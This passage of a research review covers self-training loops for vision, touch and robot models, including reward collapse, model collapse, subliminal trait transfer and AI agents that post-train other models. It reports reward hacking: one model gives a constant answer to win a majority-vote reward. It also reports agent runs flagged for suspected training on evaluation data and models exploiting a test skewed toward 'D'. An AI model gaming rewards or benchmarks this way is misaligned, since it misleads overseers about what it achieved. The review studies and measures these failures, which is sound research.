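VQS uses the same model to write the parse and to check it, so it might approve its own mistakes. Heakl and colleagues tested this by changing a number or label in 247 claims, and the checker rejected 244 of them. But the model hadn't made these errors itself, and Jin and colleagues had found that models are more likely to accept their own mistakes.

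The other figures suggest the same problem exists here. The checker rejected 5.6% of the parser's unaltered claims, but people judged at least 12.4% of the claims in the parses to be wrong. If the two samples are comparable, the checker must have accepted more than half of the parser's mistakes. Many of these may have been harmless, because some answers stay correct despite a small error. For example, reading May's rainfall as 60 instead of 62 doesn't change which month was wettest.

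The risk depends on the type of fact. Heakl and colleagues gave the same claims to four other models. Of the claims that VQS's checker had accepted, the share that at least two of these models rejected was 26.7% for diagram arrows, 8.3% for chart values and zero for claims that an object was present. Larger models agreed with each other more than small ones, so a larger checker might help more than one from a different model family.

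The fact-check also contributes less than you would expect from the method's name. Without it, the smallest model's average score fell from 62.4 to 60.9, still 1.7 points above its score before training. With an untrained parser, the score fell to 58.0, below the starting score. Training the parser on randomly chosen examples of its own output brought the score back up to 61.5, and selecting examples by their checked claims added only 0.9 points.

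Human annotations of photographs, charts and diagrams provide independent evidence that the parser improved. Measured against them, its accuracy rose by 5.0 to 7.4 points on a 100-point scale. The program supplies correct arithmetic and a matching question, but information about the image still comes from the model. For a touch sensor, a program could instead take some of its facts, such as the force on the pad, from the instrument, which the model can't influence.

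### Physical trials: learning from success and failure

When a robot tries to put a bowl on a shelf, the position of the bowl afterwards shows whether the attempt worked. A camera or simulator can record the outcome, so each attempt gets a label without a person writing one. The simplest way to use these labels is to train only on the successful attempts.

RoboCat, a robot model that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, used its own practice as training data. People demonstrated a new task, and a copy of the model tuned on those demonstrations practised it. Recordings of the practice were added to the training data for the next version. DeepMind's 2025 work on self-improving embodied models, which control robots, reduced the need to write a separate reward for each task. The model learned from demonstrations to estimate how many steps remained until a task was complete. During practice, it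 received rewards when the estimate fell, and a very low estimate counted as success. This makes practice easier to automate, but the success label is then a model's estimate and can be wrong in the same way as any other self-check.

Even a correct label contains little information. If a robot grips a pot badly, carries it across the kitchen and drops it beside the stove, the label "failure" applies to the whole attempt and doesn't identify the bad grip. Training only on successes also leaves out the situations where the robot most needs help, and is impossible if the robot never succeeds.

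### Agentic-Teacher: repairing failed runs

In *Agentic-Teacher*, Teng, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns failures into demonstrations. They used it to improve π₀, a model that generates robot movements from camera images and an instruction. They ran all their trials in simulation.

The system first runs π₀ 50 times on each task. A coding agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, looks for the moment each failed run began to go wrong. For the dropped pot, that moment would be the bad grip rather than the drop. The agent groups similar failures and writes a program to take over at that moment and complete the task. The simulator restores the scene, runs the program and reports whether it succeeded.

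The agent tests each program on one failure, then on two more, and then on the rest of the group. If a test fails, the agent studies the video and revises the program. The successful repairs and π₀'s own successes become training data. π₀ then has to perform the tasks without the agent's help.

The table compares this with training on π₀'s successes alone. It gives the percentage of successful attempts, with 50 attempts per task.

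| Simulated tasks | Before training | Successes only | Agentic-Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 79.4 | 81.4 | 87.8 |
| MetaWorld-10 | 80.4 | 85.2 | 90.6 |
| Three RoboCasa tasks | 0.0 | not possible | 30.0 |

With 500 attempts on LIBERO-10, the two-point gain from successes alone could be chance, but the 8.4-point gain from Agentic-Teacher is unlikely to be. The advantage of repairing failures is clearest on RoboCasa, where π₀ had no successes to learn from. The repairs worked better on some errors than others. In a task with two coffee pots, misaligned grips on the handle caused failure in 22% of attempts before training and none afterwards, while collisions on the way to the second pot fell only from 10% to 8%.

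### When a successful run teaches nothing

Surprisingly, the successful repairs in Teng and colleagues were useless as training data at first. In one test on LIBERO, π₀ succeeded in 0% of attempts after training on the unprocessed runs. The repair programs had moved the arm so smoothly and uniformly that the runs covered very few situations. As soon as π₀ made a small error, it was in a position that the training data didn't include.

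To fix this, Teng and colleagues ran the programs again while disturbing the arm. If ξₜ is a fresh random push at step t, the disturbance is

ηₜ = 0.85 ηₜ₋₁ + √(1 − 0.85²) ξₜ,

within fixed limits. Because each disturbance resembles the one before it, the arm drifts off course instead of trembling, and the program has to steer it back. Only runs that still succeeded entered the training data. They raised π₀'s success rate to 81%, and removing frames in which nothing moved raised it to 89%.

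A final filter used π₀ itself, which generates movements by changing random numbers step by step into actions. For each repaired run, the filter measured how badly π₀ predicted those changes before it had been trained on any repairs, and discarded runs with unusually high errors. This reduced the number of runs from 120 to 110 and raised the success rate to 95%. The prediction error was useful here because the simulator had already confirmed that the runs were successful, so the filter only had to find the ones π₀ could learn from.

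The steps were added in a fixed order, so the figures don't show what each would contribute alone. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to complete those comparisons. They also haven't shown that the method is practical outside a simulator, which can restore the scene for every revision of a program. On a physical robot, someone or something would have to put the pots back, and the robot would have to repeat its movements up to the point of failure. On two RoboCasa tasks, the system collected an average of 139 successes from 400 attempts per task. At two minutes each, including the reset, 400 physical attempts would take more than 13 hours.

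Other systems use real robots. Teng and colleagues mention RoboClaw, which has the robot reset its own scene between attempts, and Recova, which requests human demonstrations when it can't recover from a failure by itself.

### Choosing a check for a new sensor

The right check depends on what the sensor measures and on what a label claims about it. None of the studies compared all three checks on a new sensor, so the following comparison is an inference from these methods and from how the sensors work.

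| What the label describes | Inspection by people | Calculation | Test by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness of an object | Press it by hand | Compare force with depth of the press | Grip it and record how far it deforms |
| Texture | Stroke it by hand | Possible for roughness, hard for "woolly" | Drag a finger across it to measure friction |
| Fragility | Guess from experience | Needs a known material and shape | Increase the grip until it breaks |
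| Temperature in a heat image | Recognize objects, but not exact temperatures | Compare with a thermometer | Warm an object and record it again |
| Activity in a motion recording | Watch a matching video | Count steps or measure speed | Have someone perform a known movement |

People can check a label only if they can tell what the sensor recorded. Almost anyone can judge a mask on a photograph, but few people can tell from a table of accelerometer readings whether someone was climbing stairs. For such readings, annotators need a video or the object itself. This slows each judgment and may hide errors in the recording, such as those caused by a sensor slipping while it was pressed against the object.

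Handing the checking over to an AI verifier, as Meta did, would also be hard for a touch laboratory. SAM 3's verifiers started from a model that already understood images, and the first millions of human decisions were about ordinary photographs. SAM 3 still has trouble with specialized images such as thermal ones, although Carion and colleagues found that it adapts to new kinds of images with a small number of human labels. Most new sensors have no comparable starting model, so the laboratory would have to rely on its human checkers for longer.

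Calculation is the cheapest check where a physical formula connects the reading to the label. If a force F presses the fingertip in by a distance d, the measured stiffness is F/d. But the fingertip's own pad also gives way, and the two act like springs in a row:

1/k_measured = 1/k_pad + 1/k_object.

Suppose the pad has a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre. A rubber ball of stiffness 4 would give a reading of 1.33, a piece of wood of stiffness 40 would give 1.90, and a steel block of stiffness 400 would give 1.99. A program could easily reject the label "hard" for the ball, but it could hardly distinguish wood from steel, because the pad's own stiffness mostly determines both readings. A person also has to decide at what stiffness an object stops being "soft".

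A physical trial can test properties that neither inspection nor calculation reveals, but only if the outcome depends on the label. Lifting a jumper shows that the robot's grip was strong enough, not that the jumper is wool. A better trial is one whose result would differ between two possible labels. To tell the wax pear from the ripe one, the robot could press each a little harder and record whether the dent stays. But the trial may damage the object, and each attempt gives only one label.

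A touch laboratory could therefore compare every hardness label with the force reading and reserve the robot for objects where the two disagree. People would still need to handle a random sample of objects, including ones where the two agree. Otherwise the laboratory would never find cases where the photograph, the model and the formula all lead to the same wrong answer.

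## What goes wrong over repeated rounds

A check that misses a few errors may be good enough for one round of training. In a loop, the next model trains on those errors and then produces the next set of labels. Over many rounds, the labels can become less accurate while the model's confidence in them rises, and the model can learn to answer without using its new sensor. Its outputs can also become less varied or develop unintended patterns.

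### Wrong labels that confirm themselves

In loops that train on majority votes, the share of wrong labels can grow from round to round. Heakl and colleagues cite figures for two such loops. In VisPlay, the estimated share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. In the text-only R-Zero, it fell from 79% to 63%.

These figures don't necessarily mean that the solver got worse. VisPlay's proposer is rewarded most for questions on which the solver is least certain, and it gets better at writing them. Heakl and colleagues point out that votes are least reliable on those questions. The labels could therefore become less accurate even if the solver stayed the same. But the solver then trains on the wrong labels, which makes it more likely to repeat the mistakes.

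Shafayat and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter text model without a proposer, using fixed collections of mathematics problems. At each training step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each and earned a reward for each response that matched the majority answer to that problem. For comparison, the team trained the same model with rewards based on the correct answers, then tested both versions on problems from three competitions.

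At first, rewards based on voting worked about as well as rewards based on correct answers. With voting, the model's test score peaked at roughly double its starting value on all three collections, and on two of them this peak matched the best result from training on correct answers. On the third, DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, the score rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the version trained on correct answers kept improving slowly. The score also collapsed after longer training on one of the easier collections.

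After the collapse, the model wrote a string of almost random words followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This earns a perfect reward because if the model always answers 7, for example, all 32 attempts agree. The reward never depended on correctness, but early in training the model's attempts agreed most often on problems it could solve.

The collapse was easy to detect with correct answers and easy to miss without them. The reward jumped just as the test score fell, so a laboratory that monitored only the reward would have seen apparent success. The model's predictions also moved suddenly away from those of the starting model. Shafayat and colleagues measured this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

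D = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)),

averaged over the tokens in the model's answers. Here p(v) is the probability that the trained model gives to token v, and q(v) is the probability from the starting model. D is zero if the two models make identical predictions. A laboratory can calculate it without any labels, so a sudden rise makes a useful alarm.

The model did not collapse when the same team trained it on test questions. One of those tests had only 30 problems, so the model soon settled on an answer to each one and stopped changing. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large collection is more likely to cause collapse because it keeps supplying new problems. The model can then raise its reward only through a rule that works on all of them, and the simplest such rule is to give the same answer every time.

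The team tried several remedies. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set, a held-out 1% of DAPO (about 170 problems). That stopping point was close to the best one for every other test. Another was to take the votes once, from the starting model, and store them as fixed labels. Training then remained stable, and the model did about as well as with constantly updated votes. Fixed labels can't drift towards a single answer because changes in the model don't affect them.

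The last remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO, measured by the share of votes that went to the most common answer, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. The model continued to improve over three passes through the data and reached about the same level as training with correct answers on all of DAPO. This finding conflicts with the design of the proposer-solver methods, which reward proposers most for questions with weak majorities. VQS avoids the conflict by computing its answers instead of voting.

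These experiments used only text, but fixed labels would be easy to apply to touch. The laboratory could keep a copy of the original vision-language model and use it to label every batch of photographs, however much the touch model changed. This would prevent the labels from drifting but would not correct those that were wrong from the start, such as the wax pear's.

### Ignored inputs

A model can also agree with itself without making much use of the image. Skateboards are often on ramps, so a model asked what a skateboard is resting on may answer "a ramp" on every attempt, whatever the photograph shows. That answer then wins the vote, and training reinforces it. *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem visual under-conditioning. The image encoder may have captured the right details, but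 the language model answers from patterns in language instead. In the paper's example, the skateboard was on a metal ledge, which an earlier self-trained model called a ramp surface.

One sign of the problem is that reasoning scores rise while scores on tests that require close looking fall. After EvoLMM's training, a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gained 3.6 points on ScienceQA but lost 2.7 on OKVQA and 1.4 on POPE, the test for absent objects. Its captions for COCO photographs also got slightly worse.

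This evidence has weaknesses. EvoLMM's captions improved on COCO for the three larger models, although Venkatraman and colleagues claim that they get worse at every model size. EvoLMM also trained on mathematical and scientific images, so the small model may just have lacked practice with photographs. Venkatraman and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, but of the earlier methods they tested on the small model, a version of Vision-Zero trained on real-world images improved captions the most.

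Venkatraman and colleagues also measured attention inside the model. As a language model writes a token, each layer gives a weight to every earlier token, and these weights add up to 1. The share that goes to image tokens indicates how much the layer draws on the image. Across 100 photographs, this share was on average 2.84% higher after training with their method, VISE, for the two-billion-parameter model and 2.56% higher for the four-billion-parameter model, mostly in the middle and later layers. This comparison doesn't show that voting reduces attention to images, because none of these models had trained on votes.

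In VISE (Visual Invariance Self-Evolution), the model receives an unlabelled photograph, writes a short description of a prominent object, and draws a box around it. Two rewards then give the model credit only for boxes that depend on the image in the right way. VISE does not use a proposer, a solver or a vote.

For the geometric reward, a program flips, crops, rotates or shifts the photograph, and the model draws the box again. The program knows how it changed the picture, so it can calculate where the first box should have moved. If A is the calculated box, B is the model's new box and C is the smallest box that contains both, the program computes

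GIoU = |A∩B|/|A∪B| − (|C| − |A∪B|)/|C|,

where the bars stand for area. The reward is (GIoU + 1)/2, which is 1 for a perfect match. Suppose the photograph is 1,000 units wide and the first box runs from 100 to 300. After a horizontal flip, it should run from 700 to 900. If the model draws a box of the same height from 800 to 1,000, the reward is 0.67. If it repeats its first answer as though nothing had changed, the reward is 0.25.

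A model could still score well on this test by drawing a large box that doesn't depend on the named object. The semantic reward is meant to prevent this. A program blurs everything inside the first box, and the model is asked whether the object is visible, once before the blurring and once after. The reward is 1 if it answers yes and then no, and 0 otherwise. The reward is therefore 0 if the box is in the wrong place, because the object stays visible, or if the model says yes after the blurring regardless of the image. The total reward weights the two parts equally, and a separate penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

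The rewards still leave some loopholes. For example, a box around the whole photograph would pass the blurring test and still match after a flip. The penalty may help keep the model from giving such answers.

Venkatraman and colleagues trained several models for 4,000 steps on 4,000 photographs from COCO. The table gives results for the two-billion-parameter model, including its CIDEr score, which measures how closely its captions match human ones, and the share of objects in its captions that weren't in the photographs.

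| Training | COCO captions (CIDEr) | Invented objects | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 13.2% | 79.4% |
| Geometric reward only | 26.4 | 11.9% | 80.2% |
| Semantic reward only | 35.5 | 9.1% | 81.9% |
| Both rewards | 38.4 | 8.2% | 83.6% |

The semantic reward produced most of the gain. Training with random rewards left the captions close to their original quality, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the result. But CIDEr also depends on a caption's length and style, so the share of invented objects is better evidence that the model used the image more. That share fell much less in larger models, from only 11.2% to 10.8% with eight billion parameters.

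Venkatraman and colleagues report no losses on any of their 18 benchmarks. Heakl and colleagues tested the same method on two other benchmarks, LogicVista and MMStar, and found lower scores at all three model sizes. The four-billion-parameter model lost 2.1 points on LogicVista and 0.9 on MMStar. VISE was a single training run, so it provides no evidence about whether models rely less on their inputs with each round.

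After each round, a laboratory could check whether the model still uses touch by testing it with the real touch recordings and again with recordings from other objects. If the model uses touch, its accuracy should fall sharply in the second test. If that fall shrinks from round to round while accuracy with the real recordings stays high, the model is probably learning to answer without touch.

### Lost variety

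Model collapse can happen even without filters that discard rare cases. A model trained repeatedly on its own output tends to lose rare cases first and then most of its variety. The simplest example uses a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². In each round, a program draws n numbers from the current curve, fits a new curve to them, and discards the old data.

The program estimates the new variance as the average squared distance between the n numbers and their own mean. Their own mean is always at least as close to them as the true mean is, so the estimate comes out slightly low. On average the shortfall is σ²/n, which gives

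E[σ²ₜ₊₁ | σ²ₜ] = (1 − 1/n) σ²ₜ.

If n is 100, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, leaving about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100 rounds. In half of all runs, less than about 13% is left, but a few unusually wide curves raise the average. Nothing restores the lost variance, since each round uses only samples from the round before.

Rare cases can vanish in a single round. If 1% of a model's outputs describe a fingertip slipping, a sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of including none. A model fitted only to that sample would give slipping a probability of zero, so it could never produce another example.

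Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, proved a similar result for a simplified language model. Let pᵢ be the probability of word i in a given context. The chance that two words drawn at random differ, 1 − Σ pᵢ², measures variety. If each model trains only on n samples from the previous one, the expected value of this measure also shrinks each round, to 1 − 1/n times its previous value.

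Suppose the touch model describes a jumper as "soft" half the time, "woolly" 30% of the time and "springy" 20% of the time. The probability that two of its descriptions differ is then 0.62. With 100 samples per round, the expected probability falls to 0.23 after 100 rounds. Eventually only one word remains, and the chance that it is "woolly" is 30%, the same as the word's original share. Seddik and colleagues derived bounds that put the average time to reach this point between 93 and about 6,100 rounds, and their simulations suggest that this time grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per round.

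Drawing more samples slows this kind of loss, but not if the sampling favours typical outputs. *FORTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual ways of generating text select highly probable words more often than the model's probabilities imply. If this reduces the variance by 10% a round, only 35% is left after ten rounds, even with millions of samples. Filters that favour typical captions, like the one in SIcog, can have the same effect.

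### Replacing old data or adding to it

The variance shrinks far less if the program keeps the old data. Suppose it starts with n real numbers, adds n new ones from the current curve in each round, and fits the next curve to the whole collection. In round k, the collection contains k batches, and the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(nk²) instead of 1 − 1/n. These factors approach 1 so quickly that their product does not approach zero. With n = 100, about 98% of the variance remains on average, no matter how many rounds follow.

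The error in the mean is bounded too. In both procedures, the expected loss of variance equals the expected squared error of the mean. After 100 rounds of replacing the data, that squared error is 63% of the original variance, and it keeps growing towards 100%. If the program adds to the data instead, the squared error never exceeds 1.7% of the original variance.

This calculation assumes fair sampling. If each new batch loses 10% of its variance because the sampling favours typical values, a growing collection has only about 66% of its variance left after 100 rounds. That is still far more than if each batch replaced the last, which would leave almost none. Keeping all the data takes more storage and training time, since the collection becomes 100 times as large. It also keeps old mistakes, so a laboratory should be able to remove labels that later turn out to be wrong.

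Keeping the original data unchanged also matters. Shabgahi and colleagues trained text models in six stages. At each stage they added fresh human-written text, but they also had the latest model regenerate all the earlier text, so the share of real text fell from 100% to about 15%, and the models deteriorated. A recaptioning loop that overwrites its old captions does much the same thing. VILA² avoided this by keeping the original web text next to each new caption.

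To delay collapse, Shabgahi and colleagues propose Truncated Cross Entropy, a loss function that ignores any token to which the model already gave a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. Training then concentrates on the less predictable words, which tend to disappear over repeated rounds. In the Gaussian case, ignoring the 10% of samples closest to the mean would raise the variance of the rest by about 11%, roughly enough to cancel a 10% loss of variance. The threshold has to be chosen carefully, because the variance can grow out of control if training ignores too much. They report that their models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing.

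Researchers disagree about how serious the danger of collapse is outside such experiments. Shabgahi and colleagues cite one study in which as little as 1% synthetic data caused collapse. They also cite an objection, from another study, that many experiments are unrealistic because they train models only on synthetic data. Seddik and colleagues accept that a fully synthetic loop is a worst case. For a loop that combines the original data with the latest model's output, they recommend generating much less data than the original set contains.

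### Collapse in models that caption and draw

Experiments with images and text show a more complicated pattern. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, ran two loops for ten rounds each, starting from 1,000 captioned photographs from COCO. In one, the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on pictures it had made from a fixed set of captions. In the other, the captioning model BLIP-2 trained on captions it had written for a fixed set of photographs. Neither loop filtered the generated data.

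The image generator lost variety, as the theory predicts. The spread of its pictures' CLIP embeddings shrank four times as fast as when the model trained on real photographs. But the pictures matched their captions better according to the CLIP score. For the caption "a cat is sitting on top of a vehicle," later models drew less and less of the background. The caption doesn't mention a background, so removing it improves the match even though it makes the picture worse.

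BLIP-2 changed in the opposite direction. Its captions became more varied, but their grammar broke down. After ten rounds, its test captions used about 200 more distinct tokens than those of a version trained on human captions. The CLIP score rose for three rounds and CIDEr for five before each declined. Hu and colleagues think CLIP embeddings mostly reflect which objects and properties a caption mentions, so bad grammar hardly affects them.

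CLIP scores rose while both models deteriorated, so a laboratory that judged these loops by CLIP score alone would have seen improvement. A CLIP filter would also have missed the problem, because it would have accepted more of the simplified pictures. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, recommend watching for a smaller range of words and phrases, more certain predictions and worse results on rare cases. BLIP-2 would have passed the first check because its range of words did not shrink. It is safer to look for a large change in either direction and to have people read a sample of the output.

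Hu and colleagues then changed the loops to see what would slow the damage. The table shows picture and caption quality after ten rounds. FID measures how much the generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human captions, so higher is better.

| Training data in each round | Pictures (FID) | Captions (BLEU-4) |
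|---|---|---|
| The latest model's output | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| The same, generated with two different settings | 241.3 | 0.024 |
| Output of the starting model only | 242.1 | 0.039 |
| Latest output, relabelled by a frozen model of the other type | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Latest output mixed with that of a different frozen model | 194.2 | 0.071 |
| Captioner and image generator trained on each other's output | 312.5 | 0.009 |

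In the relabelling test, a frozen captioner wrote a new caption for every picture the image generator drew, so the caption matched the picture. In the captioning loop, a frozen image generator drew a new picture for every caption. Both versions helped, but when the two models trained together, each learned the other's mistakes and the results were worse than with one model alone.

The frozen models that helped most, Flux.1 for pictures and MiniCPM for captions, were newer and came from another family, so part of their benefit may come from better data rather than greater variety. The caption scores are also less certain than the picture scores, because their margins of error are large and BLEU-4 penalizes good captions worded differently from COCO's. Using more computing steps for each picture also helped, although going beyond 50 made no visible difference to the quality of the first round's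 pictures.

These were small experiments with old models, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence about current systems. The benefit of freezing a model is more likely to generalize, since fixed labels also stabilized the mathematics model. In a touch loop, the vision model that writes the labels and the touch model that learns from them should not both change without some fixed reference. If the laboratory updates the vision model, it should use data from outside the loop.

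### Inherited traits

Self-made data can pass on traits that are not visible in its content. Xie and Hu describe a study of this effect, which its researchers call subliminal learning. The researchers fine-tuned or prompted a model to prefer owls, then had it generate data unrelated to owls. They trained a second copy of the original model on that data, and it began to prefer owls too. Filtering the data for proper format did not prevent this.

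The effect appeared only when the teacher and the student came from the same starting model. It also occurred when the teacher's output was code or step-by-step reasoning. Xie and Hu warn that harmful traits could spread in the same way, and that filtering examples by their meaning would not be enough to stop them. Such a trait may not change benchmark scores, so benchmarks cannot reliably reveal it.

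A short calculation explains why the shared starting point could matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting model's by a small change Δ. On any input, its outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, as measured by squared error, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The part of this change that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

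Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. So training on the teacher's answers to any input moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, even if the input has no connection with the trait. A student with a different starting point has a different J, and its weights don't correspond to the teacher's, so this argument no longer applies. The calculation covers only a small step and doesn't predict how strongly a particular trait will spread.

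In a self-improvement loop, the model that makes the data and the model that trains on them usually have the same origin. Suppose that, after five rounds, the touch model guesses too readily when a recording is unclear. The laboratory might restart from the original weights and train on the fifth model's labels, after checking that each one looks reasonable. The habit could still return because both models share a starting point. Using labels from a model in another family would avoid this, although that model might bring faults of its own.

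Xie and Hu report that subliminal learning also occurs with images. They describe the effect as the result of a single round of training and consider it an open question whether traits persist over several rounds. Their finding also doesn't establish whether a trait can pass from one sense to another, for example when a vision-language model labels touch recordings.

The image loop run by Hu and colleagues developed an unwanted trait that nobody had put into a teacher. The captions used for training contained no gendered words, but over ten rounds the generator drew more and more women when asked for people in various occupations. This happened even in occupations where most of its pictures had shown women from the start. The pictures also became more saturated. When the researchers reduced the saturation after each round, the proportion of women in most occupations moved back towards its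 original value.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the rising saturation caused the change in gender. Another possibility is that the program they used to classify the people in the pictures may have been more likely to label someone as female when the image was brightly coloured. Human raters could settle this by classifying a sample of the pictures. In either case, the score for how well pictures matched their captions would not have revealed the problem, because it was rising at the same time. A laboratory can find such changes only by testing for them directly, with the same neutral prompts after every round.

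## Letting an AI research agent run the loop

In most of the loops so far, people wrote the recipe and a training program followed it. A laboratory can instead let an AI research agent write the recipe. Such an agent is a language model connected to software that lets it write code, start training jobs and read the results. The coding agent in Agentic-Teacher had a narrower role, repairing failed robot runs within a procedure that people had designed.

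Such an agent, taking over the touch project, might find that most errors involve hollow objects. The photographs may be misleading, the encoder may discard the relevant detail, or the labels may use "hard" in two senses. Each fault needs a different repair. The agent has to choose a repair, build a dataset, train a candidate model, test it, and decide whether to keep it, try something else or stop. A wrong decision at any step can leave the laboratory with a worse model than it started with.

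In nearly all the experiments below, the agent trains a different model from the one it runs on. Those experiments therefore test whether an AI system can improve another model, which is only part of what recursive self-improvement would require.

### Six agents, eight tasks

In *MMPostTrainBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve the open model Qwen3-Omni-30B on one task at a time. The model takes in text, images, sound and video. The eight tasks covered images, sound, video, video with its soundtrack, and repairing software from bug reports that include images. In each run, an agent had eight GPUs and up to 24 hours. The agent could choose the data, write the training code and test candidates on a development set, but it could not access the final test questions.

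The six agents were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash. Each ran in its maker's coding software and attempted every task three times, starting from scratch each time. Several members of the research team work at Alibaba, which also makes the model the agents trained.

Averaging each agent's three attempts at each task gives 48 results. In 25 of these (52.1%), the agent's model scored below the untouched starting model. Agents improved the model in 7 of 12 results on audio tasks but only 3 of 12 on video. The worst result was on Video-MMMU, a test of learning from lecture-style videos, where the models Gemini produced scored an average of 11 points below the starting model.

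The table shows each agent's average change on the eight tasks it was asked to improve and on tests of other abilities. The last column shows how far each agent's submitted model fell short of its best candidate in one run on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU image test. All figures are in percentage points.

| Agent | Target tasks | Other abilities | Shortfall from best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
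| Claude Opus 5 | +0.73 | +0.75 | 5.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | +0.67 | +0.23 | 1.45 |
| Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash | +0.09 | −1.20 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | −0.27 | +0.14 | 2.56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.76 | −1.64 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.12 | −2.83 | 3.25 |

Working longer did not reliably produce a better model. GPT-5.6-terra used 23.7 of its 24 hours on average and still finished below the starting score. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped after only 9.1 hours on average, although its models were the worst.

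### Damage to other abilities

A round of training can weaken abilities it was not meant to change, a problem called non-target regression. To measure it, Liu and colleagues took one submitted model for each agent and task and ran it on two tests from other categories. After image training, for example, they tested the model on sound alone and on sound with video.

Scores fell in 53 of the 96 comparisons. Most of the changes were small, but a few drops were large. Qwen's model for MMMU-Pro lost 9.88 points on the MMAR audio test, and a model that Gemini trained on video with sound lost 29.86 points on MMMU-Pro. Software training had a more consistent effect. All six agents' models improved slightly on images and got slightly worse on sound.

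An agent that checks only its target task can't detect this damage. If the touch agent tested only touch, it might keep a model that had become much worse at interpreting photographs. That model would then produce poor labels for the next round.

### Choosing the wrong candidate

Agents also trained better models than the ones they submitted. In one MMMU-Pro run, Claude Opus 5 trained a candidate that scored 48.63% on the final test, but submitted one that scored 43.26%. The researchers picked the best candidate afterwards by its score on the final test, which the agent could not use, so part of this gap may be chance.

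In one run, the Qwen agent's three candidates got 62, 62 and 59 of 137 development questions right. The agent correctly rejected the third, whose training answers it had cut to at most 64 tokens. The other two were tied, so it could not choose between them by score. It submitted the second, which scored 0.94 points lower than the first on the final test.

More feedback helped somewhat. When Liu and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 test its candidates 16 times instead of 4, its MMMU-Pro score rose from 40.56% to 42.09%. This was only 0.18 points above the starting model's 41.91%, so most of the gain made up for the loss seen with 4 tests.

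### Flagged runs and a test full of Ds

Liu and colleagues audited one of the three runs for each agent and task, and flagged 10 of those 48 runs for suspected violations, such as training on evaluation data. Before averaging, they replaced each flagged run's score with the starting model's score. This raised GPT-5.6-sol's average, because both of its flagged runs had scored below the starting model.

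Four of the flags concerned JointAVBench, a multiple-choice test about video with sound. The correct answer to 91.58% of its questions is "D", so a model that always answered D would beat every agent's model. In the flagged runs, Gemini's model answered D 65.91% of the time and Qwen's 72.64%. Their accuracy, calculated separately for each correct letter and then averaged, was only 45.15% for Gemini's model and 48.90% for Qwen's.

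This problem affects the main results more than the number of flags suggests. The two largest average gains in the benchmark, 4.97 points for Gemini and 3.96 for Qwen, were both on JointAVBench. Flagged runs count as no gain, so these gains come entirely from runs that the audit did not cover and that may have used the same shortcut. Without JointAVBench, Qwen's average change across tasks would be −0.46 points instead of +0.09.

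JointAVBench was also one of the tests for damage to other abilities. Claude Opus 5's models gained 6.90 and 6.08 points on it after training for other tasks. These gains might be real, but answering D more often would also raise the score. Without this test, the agent's average effect on other abilities was close to zero.

### MMResearch: keep the old model unless the new one wins

Liu and colleagues then built MMResearch, a controller that works with an existing agent. In each round, the agent selects a direction, diagnoses a failure from the actual images or recordings, debates the plan, carries it out, evaluates the candidate, records the result and decides what to do next. A memory stores successful recipes and failures for use in later rounds. The records link every diagnosis to a particular image, sound or stretch of video, so the agent can return to the evidence if a repair doesn't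 work.

The controller also stores a retained model, which at first is the starting model. A candidate replaces it only if it does better on a quick check and then on separate development data. If no candidate passes both, the agent submits the starting model.

The table compares two agents with and without MMResearch. Scores are percentages.

| Task | Starting model | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with MMResearch | GPT-5.6-sol alone | GPT-5.6-sol with MMResearch |
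|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (images) | 41.91 | 41.72 | 43.74 | 41.88 | 44.21 |
| MMAR (sound) | 72.40 | 66.77 | 72.40 | 72.31 | 72.90 |
| VideoMME-v2 (video) | 24.81 | 22.89 | 24.81 | 24.35 | 24.81 |
| OmniVideoBench (video with sound) | 39.61 | 31.86 | 39.61 | 42.99 | 42.61 |

MMResearch improved seven of the eight scores. The largest gain, 7.75 points, only brought Claude Opus 4.8 back to the starting model's score on OmniVideoBench. Four of the eight scores match the starting model's exactly, which suggests that the controller submitted the starting model unchanged. For Opus 4.8, about nine tenths of the total gain over the four tasks only recovered points that the agent had lost when working on its own.

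The gains on MMMU-Pro over the starting model are still real, and the other parts of MMResearch seem to contribute to them. Opus 4.8 scored 43.74% with the full system, 42.10% without the memory, and 42.83% without the links to images. Liu and colleagues did not test the retention rule by itself. A laboratory might get much of the benefit by adding only that rule to an ordinary agent, which would take very little effort.

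### Isolating the choice of data

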